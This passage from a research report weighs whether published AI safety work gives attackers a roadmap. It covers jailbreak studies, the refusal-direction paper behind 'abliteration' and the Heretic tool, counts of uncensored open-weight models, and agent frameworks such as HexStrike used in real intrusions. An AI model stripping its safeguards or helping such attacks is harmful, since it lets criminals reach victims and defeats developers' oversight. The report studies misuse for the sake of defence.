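That is still well under 0.15, the level below which Creo and colleagues call a difference negligible. Only the three differences above exceeded it. Creo and colleagues also found no clear trend over time in WildChat, the only dataset with dates spanning a long enough period. Users' toxicity and complexity stayed about the same, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI had updated them.

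### What toxicity scores miss

The result depends on counting toxic conversations as jailbreaks, and toxicity is a poor measure of jailbreaking. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets an obscene joke in return would count as having jailbroken it. The Chinese-linked hacker who told Gemini he was in a capture-the-flag competition probably would not, because a polite question about a computer system isn't abusive. Skilful jailbreaks often make a harmful request sound innocent, so a toxicity score is likely to miss many of them while still counting the crude ones.

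Shen and colleagues collected prompts that users had themselves labelled as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), one and a half times the length of the other prompts people shared. The largest difference Creo and colleagues found was in length. A study that identified jailbreaks by their purpose might therefore have found a wider gap, at least in length.

Most of the data are also old. The two DEF CON events took place in August 2023 and August 2024, ShareGPT has closed, and the one clear change over time dates from June 2023. Simple jailbreaks worked very well then, as Shen and colleagues found, so users had no reason to write complicated ones. Creo and colleagues suggest that limits on people's language or thinking might explain why the jailbreaks were simple, but weak safeguards explain it at least as well.

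Safeguards on some models have since become much stronger. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although testers could still break every model. The change may well lead users to attempt harder methods, and Hughes and colleagues did see more elaborate jailbreaks on criminal forums in 2026. That counts against the idea that ordinary users are stuck at a fixed level of complexity. Stronger safeguards also give them more reason to look at papers.

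### Would users copy harder methods?

Even if ordinary users' jailbreaks are simple, the danger that Creo and colleagues describe exists only if researchers produce jailbreaks that users would not come up with themselves, and users adopt them after publication. Programs such as GCG are good evidence for the first condition, since nobody would type their output by chance. Creo and colleagues' data provide little evidence on the second, and they acknowledge that it is not yet known whether laypeople would copy researchers' methods.

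GCG offers a partial test because it came out in July 2023, partway through the period some of these datasets cover. Users' messages in WildChat did not become noticeably more complex in the following months. But a few hundred users among hundreds of thousands would not have visibly changed the averages, and they would be enough to matter if they included skilled criminals.

It would not be surprising if attackers generally had little interest in academic methods. In *Jailbreaking*, a blog post for a security company connected with the university KU Leuven, Van hamme calls jailbreaking a researchers' playground. He argues that prompts need constant adjustment as companies improve their defences, whereas someone who alters an open-weight model has to do it only once. He offers no data on what attackers do, but his argument fits the behaviour of the forum users who moved to models on their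 own computers.

A ready-made prompt printed in a paper is easier to use than an algorithm described in one, because anyone can paste a prompt. Nearly four-fifths of the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied shared just one jailbreak, which suggests that a small group develops most jailbreaks and many others copy them. Stevens still found prompts from 2023 in circulation, so copying can also continue for a long time. Creo and colleagues' worry is therefore most plausible for published prompts that work as they stand, and less so for attacks that need programming skill or access to a model's parameters.

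A researcher could test whether jailbreak communities learn from academics by choosing a paper with a method unusual enough to recognise, such as *InfoFlood*, and counting prompts of that kind on Reddit, Discord and FlowGPT in the months before and after it came out. A sharp rise afterwards would suggest that users had learned from the paper, while a steady number of earlier examples would suggest that it described a method hobbyists were already using.

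## How research on refusal was turned into uncensored models

The best-documented case of a safety finding leading to a tool that criminals could use involves open-weight models. In 2024 researchers studied what happens inside a chatbot when it refuses a request. Hobbyists used the findings to make models stop refusing and have since published thousands of uncensored models.

### Refusal as a single direction

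As a model processes a request, each stage of its computation produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a concept. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depended largely on one such direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion parameters.

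When the researchers erased the direction, models could no longer represent anything along it and answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this would be unethical. The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing the model's parameters, without any further training. Anyone who downloaded the edited copy would have a model that rarely refused.

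The single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining on safety grounds, declining because the model lacks an ability, and declining because a request is unclear, and found that different kinds had different directions. But pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused harmful and harmless requests. The 2024 finding, though incomplete, was therefore good enough for people who only wanted a model to refuse less.

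### The decision to publish

In April 2024, the researchers previewed the paper in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and gave two reasons why they expected no new risk. Earlier work had shown that anyone could cheaply undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmful examples. The developers of every model in the study had also released its base model, the version before safety training. In the paper, the researchers said that their method made it only marginally easier to undo safety training.

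They also hoped that evidence of how fragile the safeguards were would help people decide whether to release more powerful models openly.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later wrote under the post that he had been partly wrong. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted an uncensored model would fine-tune one, and that a single such person would be enough because everyone else could download the result. Instead, "there was real demand" for the new method. He guesses that this was because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software libraries and tutorials for it. He still thinks the paper made little difference to whether uncensored models were available.

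Nanda's conclusion that his project did little harm calls for some caution, because he had a motive to defend his own work. He had no such motive to admit that he misjudged the demand.

His argument is strongest for an attacker who needs only one uncensored model and doesn't care which. A cheap method could matter more to someone who wants the newest and most capable model, because it lets more hobbyists remove refusals from each new release, and do so sooner.

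Fine-tuning did come first, but published research may still have helped people uncensor models. The post cites two 2023 papers as showing how to undo safety training. Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, said in 2025 that researchers had published ways to strip open models of their alignment, the training that teaches a model to act in line with human values. Talos was describing an older approach, in which people remove the refusals from a set of training examples and then fine-tune a base model on the rest. It did not name the researchers or identify a criminal who had used their methods.

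Without the 2024 paper, people could still have used fine-tuning to remove refusals. If researchers had published no method for removing refusals, uncensored models would probably have been rarer, though some hobbyists would surely have worked out for themselves how to filter refusals from training data.

### Abliteration and Heretic

Hobbyists named the new technique abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that abliterated models on the site outnumbered models uncensored in other ways.

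At first, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how language models are built. In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a program that does this automatically. The law firm Akerman summarises a Financial Times test in which a journalist used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered requests that the original had refused, including requests for working malware. The test shows that Heretic requires little skill, but not who uses it.

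Heretic's developers describe it on their Hugging Face page as an advanced implementation of abliteration and credit Arditi and colleagues' 2024 paper, so the tool's link to the research is clear. If a criminal used Heretic to remove a model's refusals, that would be a traceable use of published safety research.

Weidmann told NPR that AI models are tools, and he objects to a very small number of companies deciding what a model may say. Many people who want uncensored models share that objection or are annoyed when models refuse harmless requests. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, also sees legitimate uses for uncensored models, such as catching criminals and cybersecurity research.

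According to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Heretic's default method no longer relies on a refusal direction. It instead searches for changes that make the model react to harmful requests much as it does to harmless ones. The method's developer says the original approach often fails on the latest models. Young tested that claim on five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removing refusals had become harder in some cases but not in others.

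The 2024 paper helped start a practice that might now continue without it. Its effect is therefore hard to measure, because it could be large for 2024 and small for 2026.

Safety researchers also release uncensored models themselves. Young's study released its code and most of the models it had stripped of refusals, but withheld five versions of one model. Other researchers need such models to check the results, but anyone can download them.

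### Defences that use the same finding

Researchers have also used the 2024 finding to make refusals harder to remove. Young describes one defence that trains a model to keep refusing while the direction is missing. It cut the success rate of attacks on a small Llama model from 53% to 10%. Another defence plants decoys that mislead anyone looking for the direction, and it cut the success rate of an attack with Heretic on a similar model from 88.7% to 18%.

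These defences help only if developers build them into a model before release. Defences that protect a refusal direction may also become less useful if removal tools stop targeting it. Still, anyone who counts the uncensored models as a harm of publishing the paper should count the work on these defences as a benefit.

### Counting uncensored models

The most detailed count comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model classified 3,471 of the 17,727 results as original uncensored models, meaning somebody had deliberately removed their safeguards, and 8,164 as compressed copies that run more easily on ordinary computers. It rejected about 30% of the results as false positives.

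Copies make a model hard to withdraw. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts the profile or models of one of them, but 10a Labs says that further copies of the models that account redistributed persist elsewhere. This supports the worry that a mistake with open-weight models is permanent.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a much larger number. Three of its four researchers had also worked on *Malla*, the study of criminal AI services.

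They could not install and test every model on the site, so they mapped how 17,104 of them derived from one another and from particular training datasets. Starting from 1,218 models that they had already labelled as uncensored, a program then estimated which others were uncensored as well. A model that somebody had trained on a toxic dataset, for example, probably was. The researchers tested 84 models from the resulting list and all of them were uncensored. If 4% of the list had been wrong, a random sample of that size would have contained no errors only about 3% of the time:

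0.96^84 ≈ 0.03

The list is therefore probably accurate by the study's own definition, but that definition is broad. Lin and colleagues count any model that lacks proper safeguards and can produce harmful content, even if it never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on their list, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral released without any moderation. Their total also includes merged and compressed versions, which 10a Labs counts separately.

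| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original models with safeguards deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Those models plus compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | Any model without proper safeguards, including base models | 11,598 |
| NPR | Abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026 | Over 6,000 |

The 10a Labs figure of 3,471 is the most useful of these for the roadmap concern, because it covers only models that someone chose to uncensor. But it includes both abliterated and fine-tuned models, and for 21% of the originals, 10a Labs could not tell which technique the maker had used.

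Some of the research that counts uncensored models could also help criminals find them. Lin and colleagues said they would release their list of uncensored models and datasets, their search code and a catalogue of applications once their paper was accepted. Many of these models are already easy to find through Hugging Face's search page, so the list would probably help a criminal only a little.

### How much Heretic increased the supply

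10a Labs compared the 22 months before Heretic with the four and a half months after it. The number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 to about 338, and the number of people or accounts making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Heretic did not cause all of that increase. In the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. Applying that share to the whole period after its release gives a rough split:

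made with Heretic: 0.54 × 338 ≈ 183 a month

made in other ways: 338 − 183 = 155 a month

The number of models made in other ways thus also increased, from 89 a month to about 155. Some of these may be Heretic models that 10a Labs could not identify. But there were also more good open-weight models to modify. Chinese models, for example, rose from 1% of new uncensored models and copies in early 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025. Without Heretic, some of its users would have succeeded with an older method.

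Even with those deductions, the rise is good evidence that an easy tool increased the supply of models much more than a paper alone had. The April 2024 post included a short demonstration program, but the number of models grew fairly slowly for the next year and a half. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that code is most useful to people with less skill. The researchers could not have prevented the surge by withholding only their own code, because Weidmann and others were able to write new programs.

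More uncensored models do not necessarily mean more misuse. Someone who wants to write fraudulent emails needs only one model that works, and hundreds were already available before Heretic was released.

### What people build with them

To see what people do with uncensored models, 10a Labs searched GitHub for software that uses, recommends or defaults to one, and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and programs that process documents 16%. The rest included sexual role-play apps and coding tools.

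The study classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. This is the closest thing to a measure of misuse in this area, but there are several reasons not to read it as a crime rate.

- A language model did the sorting in a single pass, and no human checked a sample. 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong.
- The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malicious software, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards. That could include some sexual or shocking material that is not criminal.
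- An application on GitHub may have no users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars, the marks that people give to projects they like, or about seven each.
- Only nine were dedicated generators of malicious software. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which defenders use too.

The other 75% were ambiguous, so the classification could also miss harmful uses. Private software is not included, and serious criminals have little reason to publish their tools.

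In one of the clearer cases, a GitHub user offered two hacking programs that ran on an uncensored model from the Dolphin family. One was advertised as a malware generator. The user had not altered the model further, and the criminal purpose came from the programs' instructions and design. The programs had 201 and 25 stars, which suggests some interest but does not show that anyone used them in an attack.

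Lin and colleagues studied underground forums as well as public software, and on three forums they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to WormGPT. The forum activity is better evidence of criminal interest than anything on GitHub, and it fits the pattern in which a few skilled people supply methods to everyone else.

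But 32 listings are few next to 11,598 models, and the listings cover uncensored models of every kind, not only abliterated ones. According to Talos, one reason criminals might not rely on these models is that the better ones need more computing power than many people have at home, so many criminals prefer to jailbreak mainstream chatbots. Hughes and colleagues report similar complaints from forum users about slow and weak local models.

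### Did the applications depend on the research?

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Heretic did not start this increase, because growth had already sped up by the middle of 2025 and Heretic could not have contributed before November. 10a Labs attributes the growth mainly to Ollama, a program that makes it easy to download a model and run it on your own computer. Ollama appears in the descriptions of 43% of the applications, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

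This is fairly strong evidence that Heretic did not start the growth. It is weaker evidence about the role of the 2024 paper, which was already public when the growth began. People were making abliterated models for more than a year before Heretic, and some of the applications may have used them.

The best way to check whether the research contributed to these applications is to look at how the most widely used models were made. Of the applications, 499 (30%) use Dolphin models, because Ollama offers them by default. If their creator had made them by abliteration, the research would have contributed to a large share of the applications.

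10a Labs describes how he made just one of them. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned a special edition, and he used both fine-tuning and orthogonalisation. The 2024 post uses the latter term for the permanent edit that erases a direction. Only 77 GitHub projects use either that edition or Venice's own service. So even if all 77 are among the 499 Dolphin applications, they make up no more than about 15% of them:

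77 / 499 ≈ 0.15

The study does not explain how the creator made the other Dolphin models. Each version's release date and training notes would help answer this, since a version released before April 2024 cannot derive from the post or the paper. Until someone checks these, it would be wrong to attribute the whole family to the research.

The links to refusal research are clearer in the commercial market. Venice also sells access to a model whose refusals somebody removed with Heretic. Another company has named itself Abliteration. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* that the company built its newest product by removing the refusals from a Chinese open-weight model through orthogonalisation. The company advertises the model for offensive hacking and for testing the security of AI systems. It says the model will not write about child sexual abuse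 or self-harm.

In October, Wright (2026) reported that Abliteration had launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" in the same week that website owners were rushing to fix two serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Neither report connects the company's customers to an attack.

Businesses openly sell the results of a method that came out of safety research. Whether this counts as misuse depends on who the customers are. A hosted service, unlike a downloaded model, has a provider who could find that out.

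### Reuse of safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark usually includes a list of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Someone who wants to remove refusals can use the same list as examples of what models refuse. If a removal tool contained a benchmark's list, that would be traceable use of published data, separate from its use of the removal method.

The 2024 research took its harmful requests from AdvBench and two other published collections, and tested the altered models on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Heretic also compares how a model reacts to harmful and harmless requests, so it needs lists of both. Its acknowledgement of the paper does not show where those lists came from. Because the code is public, anyone could find out by comparing the tool's default lists with AdvBench line by line.

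There is firmer evidence that hobbyists use benchmarks to check their work. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares twelve versions of a Google model made by community members who claimed to have removed its safety training. The tester gave every version the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a published safety benchmark, and ranked the versions by how often they complied. Researchers designed HarmBench to show developers where their safeguards fail, but the tester treated a low refusal rate as success.

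This use of published safety data can be traced, though the users are hobbyists and not known criminals. The data probably makes little difference to how many uncensored models exist, because anyone could write a few hundred harmful requests in a day or two. A standard test may matter more for the models' quality, since users can pick the version that refuses least and makers can see which of their attempts worked.

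### How stripped models behave

Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the test of 27 models that Hadley described, included two open-weight models that other people had modified to remove refusals and posted on mainstream repositories. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

The results for all 27 models (17% compliance with a stated harmful purpose, 42% with a claim of research) include those two, so they slightly overstate how often ordinary models comply. Suppose that every model received the same number of requests and that the stripped models complied equally often whatever the stated purpose. Then the other 25 models complied at about these rates:

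harmful purpose: (27 × 17 − 89 − 100) / 25 ≈ 11%

research purpose: (27 × 42 − 89 − 100) / 25 ≈ 38%

If someone openly says he wants to hurt people, removing a model's refusals raises his chance of getting an answer from about one in nine to nearly certain. The gain is smaller but still large for someone willing to lie, and he no longer has to think of a lie, which may matter to an impulsive or unskilled person.

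Two models are a very small sample, and other tests suggest that uncensored models are less consistent. According to 10a Labs, a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of more than 8,000 uncensored models found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Some models labeled uncensored still refuse fairly often.

A model that complies with a request doesn't necessarily give useful help, as Yan and colleagues found with jailbreaks. In an experiment that Young cites, removing refusals raised the share of unsafe requests a model complied with from 10% to 47%, but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Removing refusals mainly makes a model more likely to answer, and can't give it knowledge it never had. The danger therefore grows as open-weight models become more capable, even if the removal methods stay the same.

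Ordinary models fail safety tests often enough that some attackers may not need an uncensored one. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five AI models had failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test.

### Looking for a criminal case

The evidence so far connects a paper to a tool, the tool to many models, and uncensored models to some software intended for criminal use. No case of a named offender using an abliterated model to commit a crime has turned up in press coverage of prosecutions, although people who run models on their own computers leave no record with a provider.

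NPR found two incidents that come close to documented malicious use. In one, a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. So people who discuss fraud know of the tool, but nobody has shown that the first user took the advice or made the calls.

In the other incident, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. He may have been boasting. Even if he was telling the truth, "uncensored" could mean a fine-tuned model, a base model or a commercial service, and only some of these are connected to research on refusal.

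Even Trim, whose forum guide recommended a stripped model as a fallback, did not build his own product on one.

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed at least one model, whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. More than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "heretic" were on the site in July, and many remain.

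A criminal case involving an abliterated model might be easier to trace than one involving a jailbreak. Nanda counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, so if police found one on a suspect's computer, the file name alone could show how somebody had removed the safeguards.

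## Published attack frameworks and research prototypes found in real attacks

Besides uncensored models, attackers can take software from the public web that does the hacking itself. An agent framework connects an AI model to other programs so that the model can plan a task, run the programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Developers have published many such frameworks for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. These frameworks also work against organisations that have not agreed to a test.

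In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the Chinese state-sponsored campaign it had reported in November 2025. PentAGI, which the developer group VXControl published in early 2025, runs a team of AI agents that look for weaknesses in a target and try to exploit them. Anthropic describes two actors who used PentAGI or something like it, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies and the French-speaking activist who attacked political parties. The criminal used an open-source platform against a target's web applications, where its agents tried several standard attacks without supervision. He ran it against live systems with exploitation switched on, so the agents used the weaknesses they found.

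This is traceable use of published code, but how much it says about the roadmap concern depends on who wrote the code and why. It could come from:

- academic safety research, in which scientists build an attack to show what AI can do or how a safeguard fails
- evaluation tooling, which measures a model's abilities or tests its safeguards
- penetration-testing software, which companies and hobbyists make for people who test networks

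Only academic research and evaluation tooling are directly relevant to the concern that published safety research gives attackers a roadmap. PentAGI is penetration-testing software, and AI safety researchers could not have kept it from criminals by withholding their own work. It is still useful evidence of what attackers do when someone publishes working attack code.

### Whether the November report served as a model

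In the November campaign, people chose the targets and Claude did most of the hacking in small tasks. Anthropic says this way of working has since spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also looked at 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Anthropic, high-risk actors are now distinguished from low-risk ones by orchestration, meaning how they direct AI through an operation, rather than by technical skill.

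The claim about every class of actor rests on selected cases. Anthropic chose the most notable operations for its September report, and heavy automation makes an operation more notable. The cases therefore show that many kinds of attacker can work this way, but not how many attackers do.

The operators might have learned the idea from Anthropic's own November 2025 report, but there is no public evidence that they did. Anthropic does not say that any of them had read it, and the idea was already available elsewhere. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report had run a coding agent against 17 organisations. Villager and HexStrike AI, two public tools built on the same principle, had come out that summer. The developer of a third, CyberStrikeAI, posted its first code on 8 November, five days before Anthropic published the November report.

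Copying is more plausible in a later case. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered 1,088 of the operator's prompts, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the hacking. A GPT model analysed the stolen data, and its output shaped Claude's next tasks.

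The break-ins began about six weeks after the November report, and Check Point Research notes how similar the two set-ups were. But it also says the same set-up appeared independently in unrelated criminal and state operations, and it does not mention any publication in the operator's prompts. Companies sell coding agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a hacker who buys one would probably work this way without a guide.

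The November report also contained no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, and some independent researchers disputed it for that reason. Indicators mostly help defenders, so leaving them out did not make the report less useful to an imitator. Criminals could plausibly have learned from it that the approach works. This is the attention hazard that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and it would leave no trace in anyone's code or prompts.

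### Four public tools

The developers of these tools all presented them as software for security testing.

| Tool | Published by | First public | First report of possible misuse | What the reports document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | VXControl | Early 2025 | September 2026 | Intrusions by actors who used it or similar frameworks |
| Villager | Cyberspike, a Chinese group that had sold hacking software | 23 July 2025 | September 2025 | Downloads, and a warning of likely misuse |
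| HexStrike AI | Muhammad Osama, a security researcher | About August 2025 | September 2025 | Forum talk at first, later use against real targets |
| CyberStrikeAI | "Ed1s0nZ", a developer based in China | 8 November 2025 | March 2026 | Installation on a server used in intrusions |

The evidence is weakest for Villager. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) explains that a user types a goal in ordinary language and the program has a DeepSeek model split it into subtasks, run standard hacking tools and make a new plan when something fails. Its makers may not have intended it only for honest testers. Their earlier product included AsyncRAT, a well-known program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Villager also deletes its working environments and their logs after 24 hours, although testers need records to write their reports.

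Regalado and Rousseau work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, and they document no intrusion. They report 10,030 downloads of Villager in about 50 days, an average of 200 a day. During their investigation, however, the rate was about 70 a day, so the early rate must have been much higher. Automated services that copy every new package also add to such counts, especially just after a release. The download count is therefore weak evidence of how many people use Villager, let alone how many are criminals.

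They also take Villager's presence on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to check them for viruses, as confirmation that attackers already use such tools, but an upload shows only that somebody had a copy. They mainly fear that criminals will adopt Villager as widely as they adopted Cobalt Strike, a commercial penetration-testing program. That forecast is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used Villager.

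Within 12 hours of the announcement of new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a type of network equipment, Check Point (2025) saw forum users discussing how to use HexStrike AI to find and attack vulnerable devices. One user, posting in Russian, claimed success. The tool had been public for about a month, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*, which added that attackers had reportedly used it for the whole attack, from scanning to keeping control of hacked devices. Check Point's evidence of this use came from forum posts, where boasting is common.

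Better evidence came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected China-linked actor who had deployed HexStrike and Strix, another public framework, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor added a memory program so that the AI could keep track of its findings and switch between tools by itself. Google does not report that either target was breached.

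A public tool can also help an attacker who never runs it. When APT31 told Gemini that it was testing HexStrike, the story was believable because many security researchers really were testing it.

CyberStrikeAI connects a model to more than 100 security tools. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a report by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, counts 21 servers running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. The report links only one of the 21 to a known attack. The others could belong to attackers, professional testers or students.

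Team Cymru thinks Chinese state hackers may adopt CyberStrikeAI because of its developer's contacts, but it does not identify a state group that has used the tool. In December 2025 the developer submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for China's Ministry of State Security. The developer's profile also listed an award from a vulnerability database that the ministry oversees, but the developer later deleted the mention.

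### One attacker who tried several tools

The one server that Team Cymru could connect to an attack belonged to a Russian-speaking criminal, or small group, that Amazon's security team had been investigating. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, so the attacker did not need a software flaw. Amazon could study the operation closely because the attacker had left plans, notes and code on a publicly accessible server.

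Assured (2026) reports that the same attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025 and switched to a custom system called ARXON within eight weeks. ARXON sent information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude, which returned step-by-step attack plans.

CyberStrikeAI's contribution is less clear. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had used it to carry out the attacks. Team Cymru's data show that the program was running on the server and that the server communicated with FortiGate devices, but not that the program broke into them. Team Cymru last detected it there on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended. The attacker may have tried it and stopped using it, but such scans can miss a program that is still running. Amazon's account mentions neither CyberStrikeAI nor HexStrike.

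Even so, this is a fairly good example of traceable use of penetration-testing software, and it gives some idea of how much difference the software made. Amazon judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. If such a person could replace HexStrike with a custom system in eight weeks, with AI writing much of the code, withholding HexStrike might only have delayed the attacks. But the attacker may have learned how to design ARXON from HexStrike, in which case HexStrike mattered more than its short period of use suggests. Comparing the two programs' code would help settle this.

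Other attackers succeeded without any public attack framework. Cisco Talos studied records that careless attackers had left on their computers, including their conversations with AI models. Some came from the users of Hephaestus, a private toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks. Its operators compromised several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos expects many more private toolkits because people can now build them largely by instructing an AI.

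### Attack plans that cite academic papers

Amazon also found the most direct hint that an attacker with real victims had used academic work on AI. The FortiGate attacker's plans referred to academic research on offensive AI agents, and Amazon suggests that the attacker follows this research.

But an AI model wrote the plans. Models learn from published papers and often add references unasked, so the attacker may never have looked at the research. Amazon does not name the papers. If some came out after the model's training ended, that would suggest that the attacker, or a search tool the model was using, had looked for them. A paper that the attacker had saved or pasted into a prompt would be stronger evidence.

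The research probably made little difference to the break-ins themselves, which relied on weak passwords. Amazon found that the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on when a target was well defended. The plans may have helped more once the attacker was inside a network, but the attacker struggled there too whenever conditions differed from the plan.

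Attackers can also use AI to find and read published research. Talos describes a French-speaking operator who gave an AI standing instructions to start several research agents before writing code for any new service. The operator used AI to gather public research on React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software, and to expand published demonstration code into a program that steals passwords and access keys. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the operator's files contained data from 54 of them, or about 0.6%.

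This is traceable use of published security research, though not of AI safety research. An attacker's AI could find and use a safety paper in the same way, without anyone in the group opening it. Investigators would then find no papers in a suspect's bookmarks, but the AI's logs might list every page it had read.

Published demonstrations do not always work, though. According to SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware*, an early public exploit for React2Shell caused alarm until researchers found that an AI had written it and that it was useless.

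### Evaluation tooling in an attacker's kit

None of the frameworks identified in these attacks came from a university or an AI safety organisation. That may be because developers of penetration-testing software want other people to use it, whereas academics often write code to produce the results in one paper.

A case from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, comes closer to evaluation tooling. An attacker had set up a general-purpose public agent framework with a DeepSeek model to write code, choose targets and make decisions. The attacker's version had three add-ons for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. Two were for hacking and searching the internet for targets. The third, which came with the framework, was for jailbreaking AI models.

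People who test a model's safeguards use software like this, so its presence in an attacker's kit counts as traceable use of a public jailbreaking tool. The tool may not derive from published safety research, because hobbyists also write and share such tools. Its presence also does not show that the attacker needed it. In the records Talos studied, most attackers got help from AI models simply by saying they owned the target or had permission to attack it.

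The case does show how published jailbreaks can reach people who never look for them. Someone who installs a popular framework gets any jailbreaks its developers included, much as customers of criminal chatbots get a jailbreak the seller found.

### PromptLock and other research mistaken for crime

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. As it ran, PromptLock used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched a computer for valuable files, copied them and encrypted them. ESET had found the program on VirusTotal and had not seen it used against anyone. ESET said from the start that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, but much of the news coverage treated it as a new criminal threat.

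Researchers at New York University's engineering school then explained that they had built PromptLock to study whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack from beginning to end, and that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. Nothing in the files showed that a university had produced them. ESET added this explanation to its announcement and continued to describe PromptLock as the first known ransomware of its kind.

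The supposed criminals behind PromptLock were academics, and the program had no victims, so counting it as an attack would have been a mistake. That mistake could easily have supported the concern that published research gives attackers a roadmap. The researchers' paper appeared within days of ESET's announcement, and an analyst who noticed that PromptLock worked just like the program in the paper might have concluded that criminals had copied it, when the same researchers had written both.

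The prototype still carries some risk. VirusTotal lets paying customers download files that others upload, so the researchers in effect released their program to a limited group. But there is no public evidence that a criminal has used it.

In a case similar to PromptLock, SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, found MalTerminal, a program that uses a commercial AI model to write ransomware or code for controlling a victim's computer. Traces in the files strongly suggested that a security researcher or company had made it. SentinelLABS nevertheless took it as proof that ransomware criminals can get past AI companies' safeguards. The program showed that this was possible, but it was not an example of a criminal doing it.

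The SentinelLABS article names three malicious programs that call on a language model as they run: QUIETVAULT, MalTerminal and PromptLock. Only QUIETVAULT, a password stealer, seems to come from criminals. The article presents PromptLock as an early sign of where ransomware is heading without mentioning that academics wrote it. Three programs are too few to estimate how often research prototypes appear among such malware, but prototypes can make up a large share of a short list. SentinelLABS warns that analysts know little about how attackers use AI and can easily read too much into a few cases.

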